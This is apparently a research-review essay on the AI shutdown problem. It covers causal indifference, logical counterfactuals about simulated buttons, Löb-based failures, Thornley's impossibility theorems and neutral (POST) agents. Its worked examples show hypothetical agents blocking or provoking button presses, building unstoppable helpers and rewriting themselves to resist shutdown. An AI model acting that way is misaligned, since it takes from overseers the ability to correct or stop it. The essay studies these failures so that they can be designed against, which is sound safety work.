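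Armstrong's remedy adds another compensation term for the change in forecasts. In the example, it would take back the 95 and restore the 5 that the old module would have given, so the agent would gain nothing from the swap. A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* had thought the main problem was the incentive to "gerrymander" probability, which is another name for managing the news. A term that cancels changes in the forecasts leaves that incentive in place wherever the compensation still conditions on the button.

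Taylor's utility function contains no forecasts, so a successor that inherits it and knows more will have no outdated estimate to exploit. Its extra knowledge will help it plan better for the jammed worlds and for those where the mechanism presses the button.

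## Logical counterfactuals about the button

The operators of a shutdown button may also have the agent's source code. They could run a copy of the program in a simulation, watch what it does, and then decide whether to press the real button. The real agent's later actions cannot cause the copy's behaviour. But both run the same program, so they act alike in the same situation, and the operators' decision depends on what that program outputs.

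An intervention on the real button cuts this dependence and every other influence on that button. But it doesn't affect the copy, which may face its own simulated button.

### A rehearsal with its own button

Nobody seems to have worked through such a case with numbers, but the four first moves extend to it easily. Suppose the operators rehearse the agent's work in a simulation that the program can't tell from reality. Simulated people press a simulated button with the usual probabilities, 0.4 if the program works and 0.1 if it blocks the button. A press in the rehearsal makes the operators cautious, so they give the real agent fewer resources, which lowers U_N by 6.

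If the designers hold only the real button up, working is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 under U_N, and blocking is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4. Safe shutdown is worth 5 after either move. Combining these values at q = 1/2 gives 6.3 for working and 6.7 for blocking. An agent that treats its program's output as its choice will therefore block the button in the rehearsal, and the real agent, which runs the same program, will block the real button too.

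An agent that follows causal decision theory and is sure it is not the copy has no such motive to block, because the rehearsal is over and blocking now would only lose it a unit of U_N. If the agent isn't sure, it does have the motive, because it might be the copy, and blocking in the rehearsal would cause the good result.

The operators don't have to predict the agent perfectly. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), imagine programmers who know an agent well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory treats the programmers' move as fixed. If they cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so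 the agent defects. But if the programmers copy the move they predict, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

Many decision theorists think it rational to defect even against an exact copy of oneself. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, because the causal calculation includes impossible cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. They want the agent to ask what would follow if its algorithm had a different output, not just if its own hardware did something different.

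### Supposing something impossible

The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, like the result of a sum. If the program outputs "work", it is impossible for it to output "block". The supposition that it does is called a logical counterfactual, or in philosophy a counterpossible.

Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If P = NP were true, much of the encryption that protects the internet would fail, and this conditional would still seem right after someone had proved P = NP false. Formal logic doesn't support that intuition, because a contradiction implies every statement (the principle of explosion). From the disproved claim, one can equally well derive that the encryption would hold.

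Whether the button is pressed can also be a matter of logic. If the operator follows a fixed procedure that takes the agent's code as input, a good enough reasoner can work out that she will press the button. Supposing that she doesn't press it then contradicts something the agent knows.

A causal intervention creates no contradiction if the agent's model is only a list of equations, since none of the remaining equations conflicts with the new value. A contradiction does arise if the agent also knows a theorem about what the operator's procedure outputs. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* raised this problem for the design's two subagents, which have to keep working in worlds where they believe a logical contradiction. Wentworth replied that the same oddity affects every agent that follows causal decision theory. He thought part of the answer was that the intervention belongs to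 the agent's planning machinery, but said he didn't yet understand the rest well enough to apply it to the new design.

A version of this problem had already come up in the 2014 discussion of Soares's formula. Using the formula requires supposing that an observation is not on the list of those that count as a press, but logic determines whether an item is on a given list. A commenter asked whether the supposition meant that whoever wrote the list "made a different decision that day". They suggested supposing instead that a random process had erased part of the list, but weren't sure this would work.

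### Surgery on a graph

Soares and Fallenstein first try adding a node to the causal graph for the output of the agent's algorithm, with an arrow to every event that this output determines. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, arrows run from the node to both players' moves. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the node to that action, follows the change along the arrows and calculates the expected utility. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives 2 and "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

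The main defect is that nobody knows how to draw the graph. An accurate model of the world contains transistors rather than algorithms, so the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, even if somebody had disguised it or rewritten it in a different programming language. The agent would also have to recognise inexact copies. For example, if an opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the opponent's move needs one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of chance.

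It is also unclear how far a change in the agent's output should spread. Some algorithms resemble the agent's without referring to it, and some people base their decisions on a rough model of the agent. A graph would have to show how much the outputs of those algorithms and the decisions of those people change with the agent's output.

For the shutdown problem, designers would have to mark every copy and prediction of the program, and also every button that a copy might face. Marking the copies but not their buttons can be worse than marking neither. In the rehearsal example, an agent whose graph leaves out the copy treats the rehearsal's result as fixed, so it doesn't block the button. An agent whose graph includes the copy but not the simulated button does block it. Designers can't leave out the copies, though, because the design would fail once the agent discovered them.

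### Searching for proofs

The second method does without a graph. It describes the whole world as a program E() that contains the agent's program A(). The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome o it tries every action a, looking for a proof of

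A() = a → E() = o,

where the arrow means "implies". It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

Against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3 and then for a proof that defecting yields 3. Neither exists. It next finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. The designers don't have to tell it where the copy is, because the proof already accounts for the copy making the same choice.

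This procedure needs an oracle that can always tell whether a proof exists, and no ordinary program can do that. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define a good decision, not write a practical program. More seriously, the method works only if a proof exists, and there may be none if chance affects the outcome or other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

Even an agent that finds its proofs can do badly against a person who relies on being predicted. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the longer version of the paper by Soares and Fallenstein, describes a game in which a human and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The human writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee this, and the agent writes 1.

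The main defect of proof search is that it relies on logical implication, and in logic a false statement implies everything. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and the options high, medium and low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "medium", and therefore proves that if it did, the outcome would be 3. If the search tries medium before high, it picks medium as the program's best option.

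### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can make this mistake about its own options. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would give it more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough always finds such a proof, though none should exist, and takes the $5.

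The reason is Löb's theorem. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that a statement P is true if P is provable in the system, then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, since a false condition implies anything.
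4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and arithmetic can prove this by the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid. Its conclusion, that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10, is true only because the agent never takes the $10.

The result depends on what the agent knows about its own search. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that know the order in which they try possible payoffs. Its theorem implies that such an agent takes the $5 if the first payoff it tries for taking the $10 is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for taking the $5. An agent that first tests whether taking the $10 yields $0 and taking the $5 yields $5 therefore wrongly takes the $5.

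Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that researchers call playing chicken with the universe. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. Taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false, so if arithmetic proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof. The agent can then no longer dismiss the $10 on the grounds that it won't take the money.

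Trying the highest possible payoff first has the same effect, and Benson-Tilsen shows that no other search order guarantees the best result for this kind of agent. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe already searches in this order, so it judges its own options correctly and makes mistakes only about other programs. Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with playing chicken, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite itself.

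Uncertainty does not easily solve this problem. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake within that 95%. In another of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to come with insanity and other misfortunes, so it keeps going left.

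Agents that assign probabilities to logical statements have a similar problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers agents whose probabilities come from an internal market of traders. A rich trader can make an action look so bad that the agent never takes it. Because the trader's claim is then never tested, the trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round. The post compares playing chicken to having the agent occasionally take each action at random, which produces some real data about each.

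### When a press is provable

The operator who reads the source code can also be treated as a program for this illustration. None of these papers applies the result to a shutdown button, but the running example shows what could happen. Suppose the operator provably presses the button if and only if the agent provokes her. A proof-based version of causal indifference would give each move the highest U_N provable from "the button is unpressed" and the highest U_S provable from "the button is pressed". Let the highest possible values be 11 for U_N and 5 for U_S.

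| First move | What the operator provably does | U_N from "unpressed" | U_S from "pressed" | Score by proof, q = 0.5 | Score by intervention, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Leaves the button alone | 10 | 5, from a contradiction | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Block the button | Leaves the button alone | 9 | 5, from a contradiction | 7 | 7 |
| Provoke a press | Presses it | 11, from a contradiction | 5 | 8 | 7 |
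| Build an unstoppable helper | Leaves the button alone | 11 | 5, from a contradiction | 8 | 5.5 |

A move receives the best value on the list whenever a supposition about the button contradicts what the operator provably does, so provoking a press and building the helper now both beat working. If the operator would provably press the button no matter what the agent did, every move would get 11 for U_N, and the agent would have no reason to prefer working to blocking.

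Playing chicken can't fix this. An agent can falsify a proof about its own action by doing the opposite, but to falsify a proof that the button will be pressed, it would have to stop the press, which is the interference the design is meant to prevent.

The designers could make both states of the button possible for the agent. Taylor's die does this, because the agent can't prove in advance which state the die will produce. Using the die is like having the agent try out actions at random, and it has a similar weakness. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals once as a random experiment, the interviewer can't predict the theft and may not think it worth punishing. A settled habit of stealing would keep the agent from getting the job, so the agent would draw the wrong conclusion about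 the habit from the experiment.

The agent can learn from a jammed button what happens when the button fails without warning, including people trying other ways to stop the agent. That isn't a good guide to what would happen if nobody had wanted to press the button.

### Intervening on every simulated button

In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth suggested that one would presumably handle predictors by intervening on all simulated instances of the shutdown button, which he described as an approach in the style of functional decision theory. Under that theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses the output of its decision function while taking into account that the same function may run elsewhere.

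The suggestion succeeds in the rehearsal example. With both buttons held up, the rehearsal no longer takes any resources from the agent, so the scores return to 7.5 for working and 7 for blocking, and the agent works.

A logical counterfactual can also help against the rival machine whose reward of 6 units of U_N led an updateless agent to ignore a press. Suppose the rival predicts the agent's behavior by running a copy of it and pressing a simulated button. In the calculation of U_N, the intervention holds the simulated button unpressed too, so the copy keeps working whatever its policy for a press, and the rival gives the reward either way. Obedience now scores 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5, while disobedience still scores 8.

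But if a rival reads the code and works out what the program does after a press, there is no simulated button to hold in the up position. The payment again depends on the agent's policy, and disobeying yields 8, compared with 7.5 for obeying. A usable version of Wentworth's suggestion would therefore have to specify what counts as an instance of the button. A detailed simulation contains one and a proof about the program doesn't, but an operator's rough mental picture of how the agent would react is somewhere in between.

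The rule would also have to specify whether all the buttons must be in the same state. Operators may well press a simulated button to test the program while leaving the real one alone. If the agent supposes that every button is stuck in the unpressed position, it expects the testers to press the simulated button, see the copy keep running and become alarmed. It then has a reason to prevent their reaction, just as it had a reason to prevent attacks by people whose real button had failed. Letting the simulated button work normally would avoid this problem, but would again give the agent a motive to influence the test.

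Wentworth's suggestion takes up part of one sentence, and nobody seems to have published a worked-out logical version of causal indifference. To build one, designers would have to specify which logical facts change when the agent supposes the button is in a certain state, and which stay fixed.

### Whether such a theory is needed

A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the five-and-ten problem arises only because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, so that they can reuse tools for finding proofs. The commenter finds the limits of this approach unsurprising and doesn't think it particularly hard to invent a formal system that avoids the problem.

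*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* attempts such a fix. A reader replied that it amounted to a causal intervention and so might not solve the harder problems that proof-based UDT was designed for. The author answered that the aim was only to get very simple decisions right.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes a broader case for causal decision theory, arguing that it already gives the right answer in actual problems, meaning problems with no fantastic elements. One test case is a lesion that makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking doesn't cause the lesion, so causal decision theory recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it, and functional decision theory does too.

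This argument has less force for a shutdown button. Developers can easily run a copy of a program to see what it chooses before they deploy it, though a being that can predict a person's choice almost perfectly may be unrealistic.

Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that no counterfactuals are objectively correct. They think the problem would remain even then, because people do manage to take the $10, and nobody can yet say in general how. A person who imagines taking the $5 may think "I'd have to be blind", which is absurd but harmless because they still take the $10. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10 and choose the $5 as a result.

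Soares and Fallenstein argue that without a precise account of a good decision, it is hard to justify much confidence in a practical method that approximates one. They also ask what to do if no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists. Designers could have the AI work out which decision theory people would want it to use, but they would have to trust its decisions enough to give it that task. Designers who settled for causal decision theory would still have to specify which part of the hardware counts as the agent's action, and what happens if a transistor overheats. Logicians are still working on the general problem, most recently in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

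Designers may not need a general theory for some copies. Benson-Tilsen points out that if the world responds only to what a program does, one can evaluate a policy by putting a different program in the agent's place, without supposing that a program outputs something it doesn't. The operators could evaluate candidate programs this way, replacing the program in the real machine and in every rehearsal they run, and holding all the buttons in the state they want to consider. They know where these copies are because they made them. The method doesn't cover copies that outsiders run, or predictions that the agent learns of only after it has started work. To allow for those, an agent would need to recognise its own program in the world, which is why Benson-Tilsen studies the harder, proof-based version.

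## Impossibility theorems and agents with incomplete preferences

Each design so far makes the agent indifferent to the button but causes it to make some other mistake. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that give a general reason to expect this. They apply to agents that meet a short list of conditions, most of which a useful agent seems to need. Together, the theorems suggest that such agents will often try to cause or prevent a button press, so designers have to find a condition that an agent can safely violate.

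Unlike the theorems in "Corrigibility", these don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. They concern its preferences between trajectories and between lotteries. A trajectory is the full course of events from the agent's first action until it shuts down, and a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories.

### Three theorems

| Premise | In plain words | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Adding or removing other options doesn't change which of two lotteries the agent prefers | 1, 2, 3 |
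| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its own next choice and takes it into account now | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to the agent | 1 |
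| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | 1 |
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly equally good | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | Two trajectories are equally good if they yield the same at every step and the press comes at the same step | 3 |
| Patience | The agent will sometimes give up something now to get more later | 3 |

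In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose that these actions make the chance of a press 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, and change nothing else. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it reliably tries to prevent a press. If its preference runs the other way, it reliably tries to cause one. For an agent that prefers no press, the proof goes like this:

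1. By Backward Induction, the agent treats each action as a lottery between an unpressed outcome and a pressed one.
2. The three unpressed outcomes differ only in what the agent did to the button beforehand. By the two indifference premises, it finds them equally good, and likewise the three pressed outcomes.
3. By Transitivity, it prefers every unpressed outcome to every pressed one.
4. By Better Chances, it prefers a 90% chance of the unpressed outcome to a 60% or a 10% chance, so it tries to prevent the press.

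Thorstad objects that nobody has yet asked this agent to stop. He compares it to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human preferences might dislike trajectories in which it disobeys a request, and so violate the premise about attempted manipulation. Thornley considers training such a dislike into the agent but doubts that designers could rely on it. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of manipulation that came up in training, and a large enough opportunity might outweigh the dislike.

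The second theorem shows how rarely an agent with complete preferences can be neutral about shutdown. Suppose such an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short trajectory or a long one. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in the short trajectory and 2 in the long one, it must prefer 4 in the short one to 2 in the long one, and 3 in the long one to 3 in the short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30, it prefers either early or late shutdown.

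The first theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by manipulating the button, and the third drops this assumption. A reasonably patient agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it is indifferent between shutting down straight after finding the 50 facts and shutting down one unproductive step later, it will give up those 50 facts to postpone shutdown by a step, and more patient agents will give up more.

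For each premise, Thornley asks whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether this would keep the agent from manipulating the button. On a first look, he finds no premise for which both answers are clearly yes.

### Which premise causal indifference gives up

Thornley doesn't discuss causal indifference, which scores a plan by a weighted sum of U_N with the button held up and U_S with it held down, but he says that Armstrong's compensation violates Option Set Independence. Causal indifference with a fixed weight satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, because it gives every plan a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives.

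Whether the agent violates Better Chances depends on what counts as a preference. The agent values continued work at 10 under U_N and a safe shutdown at 5 under U_S. If that amounts to preferring the unpressed outcome, the agent violates Better Chances, because it won't do anything to make that outcome more likely. Thornley thinks Better Chances is close to a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty.

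Thornley elsewhere defines a preference as a reliable choice. By that definition, an agent that wouldn't choose either state of the button over the other has no preference between them, and Better Chances still holds. But the agent then violates an assumption Thornley makes before listing his premises, that an agent ranks actions by the lotteries they lead to.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. After the first, a project fails half the time, and people press the button exactly when it fails. After the second, people press the button at random half the time, and each press ruins the project. Both actions lead to the same lottery, with a 50% chance of success and no press and a 50% chance of failure and a press. If success is worth 10 and failure 0 under U_N, holding the button up makes the first action worth 5 and the second worth 10. An agent that uses do(...) needs to know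 whether the press causes the failure or the failure causes the press, but a lottery only specifies how often they occur together.

Causal indifference violates the assumption, but it does more damage than escaping the theorem requires. To escape the theorem, an agent only has to be unmoved by the chance of a press, and such an agent could still refuse the bet on hand and signal. A causally indifferent agent accepts that bet because it also misjudges everything that usually accompanies a press.

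### A cycle of preferences

A forum post proves a similar result from only two conditions. The first, "sane pure bets", requires that if two actions make some event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The second, weak indifference, requires the agent to prefer action A to action B if A is better both given that the event happens and given that it doesn't. An agent that met the second condition would never give anything up to change the event's probability.

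In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent sends a courier to one of them with a bet on which will win. The courier argues for peace so well that the country he visits will probably surrender. He charges 0.1 to deliver a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Chance that Northland wins | Worth if Northland wins | Worth if Southland wins | Expected worth |
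|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer the second row to the first. Weak indifference makes it prefer the third row to the second, because the third is worth 0.1 more whoever wins. The first condition also makes it prefer the fourth row to the third, and weak indifference makes it prefer the first row to the fourth. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can meet both conditions. The same numbers work if the event is a press of the shutdown button.

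The proof defines weak indifference by conditioning, and an agent that uses do(...) doesn't always satisfy that definition. Suppose a project is equally likely to succeed and earn 10 points or fail and earn 0, whether or not the button is pressed. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button after a fifth of the failures and never after a success. By giving up 1 point, the agent can make them press it after every failure and after 60% of the successes.

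| | Average given a press | Average given no press | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 0 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Influence people | 2.75 | 9 | 4 |

Influencing people looks better in both columns because it moves successes into the pressed group and failures out of the unpressed one. Weak indifference therefore requires the agent to give up some utility for this influence, which is managing the news again. An agent that intervenes on the button calculates 5 for leaving people alone and 4 for influencing them, whether or not the button is pressed, so it leaves them alone.

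Rewriting the condition with do(...) removes this flaw but doesn't break the circle. In the war example, each bet's value depends only on who wins, so conditioning and intervening give the same numbers. With equal weights, a causally indifferent agent scores the four rows at 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. Its ranking is consistent, but it gives up sane bets, since it bets on Northland and hands the bet to the man who will make Northland lose.

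One commenter suggested that the agent could toss a coin between the second and fourth rows, which is worth 0.8 whoever wins and gives each country an even chance. This works well in this example, but the circle among the four original actions remains, and the agent would have to choose between them if it couldn't randomise. Another commenter proposed that the agent should care only about cases where its switch stays on. The post's author replied that such an agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will turn it off. The author wanted designers to look for agents that violate one of the conditions only to a limited extent, with a known bound on the losses.

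A third commenter rejected the sane bets condition. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence through careful studies that people approve, or through a virus that works sooner and also makes people love the AI. Neither plan is likely to lead people to press the shutdown button, so an AI that follows the condition would release the virus. The commenter concluded that a solution needs counterfactuals and proposed "causal utility mixing", which is the same as causal indifference. The commenter knew that no ordinary utility function represents this rule and hoped someone could show that the rule is stable when the agent can modify itself.

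However, the rule doesn't solve the commenter's own example. The virus produces its benefits sooner even with the button held in the up position, so it raises the U_N term. The agent would reject the virus only if U_S penalised it heavily enough.

### Preferences within one length

Thornley's own solution is to give up Completeness. *The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post with almost the same title as the paper, distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with three dollars each will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a career as an accountant and one as a clown may still be undecided after the accountant's salary rises by a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap.

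He wants agents that have a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, where the length is the time until shutdown. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent can have almost any preferences. He now calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". For example, a POST-agent that wants paperclips prefers a long trajectory with two paperclips to a long trajectory with one, but has no preference between either of them and a short trajectory with any number of paperclips.

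Real choices are between lotteries, so the condition must be combined with others that Thornley expects any competent agent to meet. The argument has three steps.

1. An agent that meets POST and a few consistency conditions also lacks a preference between lotteries that have no length in common.
2. An agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't pay to change their probabilities. A customer who has no favourite among the flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias it.
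3. Changing when shutdown is likely to come means moving probability between outcomes of different lengths, so the agent won't pay to do it. Thornley calls this neutrality.

In his example, an agent makes paperclips and can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
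| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each of the two possible trajectory lengths, finds that allowing it is better at both, and so allows it.

A POST-agent chooses at random between lengths, but Thornley argues that it need not choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, because a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero. Both options in the table can end early or late, so they are lotteries over the same lengths, and the agent can have preferences between them.

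Neutrality doesn't determine which plan an agent chooses when one is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. Suppose an agent can either earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 later, if it is still running. To compare these plans, it needs a utility function for each shutdown time and a rate of exchange between them. Designers could set the rate by training the agent to be indifferent between an extra dollar if shutdown is early and an extra dollar if it is late. Investing, which yields $0 if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late, is then as good as a plan that yields $1.50 in both cases. That plan yields more than $1 whenever shutdown comes, so the agent invests.

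With Transitivity and a weak form of independence, this argument works for any finite set of lengths. The agent maximises

Σ E[u_l | length l, a],

where u_l is its utility function for trajectories of length l and a is its action. The probability of each length doesn't appear. The agent behaves as if it were sure that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes, which is the independence that causal indifference builds in through do(...). Here it comes from the agent's preferences and requires no counterfactual. The agent can know perfectly well that its actions affect the timing.

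### The same tests for both routes

Neither agent will give anything up to make shutdown earlier or later, which makes both reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can add $1 to its user's account by honest work, or $2 by theft. It will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down first, and its chance of avoiding shutdown is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing $3, but whether or not the agent is shut down early, it gets $1 more by stealing, so the neutral agent steals. A causally indifferent agent would steal too, provided the theft didn't make the outcome worse if it was shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, because it won't resist.

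The agents differ in how they suppose a given length. The neutral agent conditions on it, so it can manage the news. For example, say an agent will end up with $2 half the time. The other half of the time it could make $5, but people will probably shut it down before it gets past $2. Building a robot to prevent this shutdown would make an early end less likely only in the $5 case.

| | $2, late shutdown | $2, early shutdown | $5, late shutdown | Average if early | Average if late |
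|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.33 |

If the robot is free, the agent builds it. Thornley points out that arranging this uses resources, and that the agent has to do it in advance because it wouldn't pay to resist after learning which case it was in. At a price of $1, the robot would lower the two averages to 1 and 2.33, so the agent wouldn't build it. With equal weights, however, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for it. A causally indifferent agent has no reason to build the robot, because supposing a late shutdown leaves the two cases equally likely.

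Conditioning also lets the agent treat survival as evidence of its own power. If it resists shutdown and survives, it may conclude that it can make many more paperclips, which makes resisting look better in the late case. Thornley expects this effect to be small, because surviving after spending very little on resistance would be even stronger evidence of power.

However, conditioning protects the agent from some bad bets. The table compares the two agents on three bets, assuming equal weights and money that is equally useful in both cases. The button always works, except in the second row.

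| Bet | True value | Causal indifference | Neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 if hand and signal disagree, otherwise lose 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| A coupon that pays $1 without a press, when a press is 99% likely | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Back the state that the agent has just made unlikely, not the likely one | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The neutral agent refuses the first bet because it keeps the link between hand and signal, which agree whether shutdown comes early or late. It overpays for the coupon because it ignores how likely each shutdown time is, even when it has strong evidence. The third row uses the figures from the war. Neutrality is weak indifference applied to the time of shutdown, so the proof on the forum applies to it, and the neutral agent must refuse some sensible bets.

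Helpers are a harder problem for the neutral agent than for the causally indifferent one. The neutral agent has no U_S, so nothing in its goal favours a safe shutdown of what it leaves behind. It builds the unstoppable helper because that helper speeds up the work before any shutdown, early or late. A causally indifferent agent at least weighs the helper's effect on U_S. Thornley argues that the easiest helper for an AI to make is a copy of itself, which would also be neutral, and that training a different kind of agent would take effort that people could notice. That is plausible for helpers that are agents, but it doesn't cover the control software for heavy machinery in "Corrigibility", where leaving out the stop command saves work.

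A similar gap exists whenever the agent can resist shutdown without sacrificing anything. Thornley describes an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. He recommends several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

### Drift towards complete preferences

An agent with preferential gaps can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose it starts with a long trajectory worth $2. It has no preference between that and a short trajectory, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short trajectory and a long one worth $1, so it may swap again and end up a dollar poorer. An agent that foresaw this might fill in its missing preferences to avoid the loss. By the second theorem, it would then usually care when it shuts down.

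Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's later choices depend on options it has already turned down. Thornley thinks this hardly matters for an artificial agent, as long as designers can train it to keep to its plans. He also notes that in deployment, where every option gives some probability to every length, the agent's preferences are already complete.

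Another kind of drift can still occur. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent faces a choice about shutdown. After tails, the agent has a long trajectory worth 1. After heads, it can allow shutdown, which then comes early 80% of the time, or resist, which lowers that chance to 20%. An early shutdown leaves it with 1 either way, and a late one leaves it with 6 if it allowed shutdown and 5 if it resisted.

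Once the coin has landed heads, the neutral agent allows shutdown, because given a late shutdown allowing is worth 6 and resisting is worth 5, and the early case is the same. Before the toss, it evaluates whole plans. Given a late shutdown, a plan to allow is worth (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.6 = 1.83 on average, and a plan to resist (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.9 = 2.78. The agent therefore prefers that its later self resist, and has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will.

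Thornley agrees that this is a concern. He expects such rewriting to be difficult and to take a lot of resources, and he expects an agent that doesn't mind being shut down to do it in the way that takes the fewest, which people would probably notice. A causally indifferent agent has no motive to rewrite itself here, because allowing shutdown is better both before and after the toss. Its preferences are also already complete, although its weights can give it other reasons to change itself. The two-subagent design does have gaps in its preferences, because an action that only one subagent favours is neither better nor worse than the default. The subagents close many of these gaps by contract.

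### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley proposes training the agent as usual but lowering its reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. Because the agent can't see or remember the lengths it chose before, it can't alternate between them, so its best policy is to choose at random. In 2025, he and four co-authors reported that this worked well on simple reinforcement-learning agents.

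Thorstad describes a larger experiment from 2026, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues train neural networks in small grid worlds. The agent moves one square at a time and collects coins, and it can step on a button that postpones the end of the game. The researchers score each agent on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins expected at length l / most coins attainable at length l)

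With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an agent that picks each half the time, about 0.47 for one that picks one of them 90% of the time, and 0 for one that always picks the same length. Usefulness is 1 for an agent that does as well as possible in whatever time it has. Cullen and colleagues report nearly optimal scores on both.

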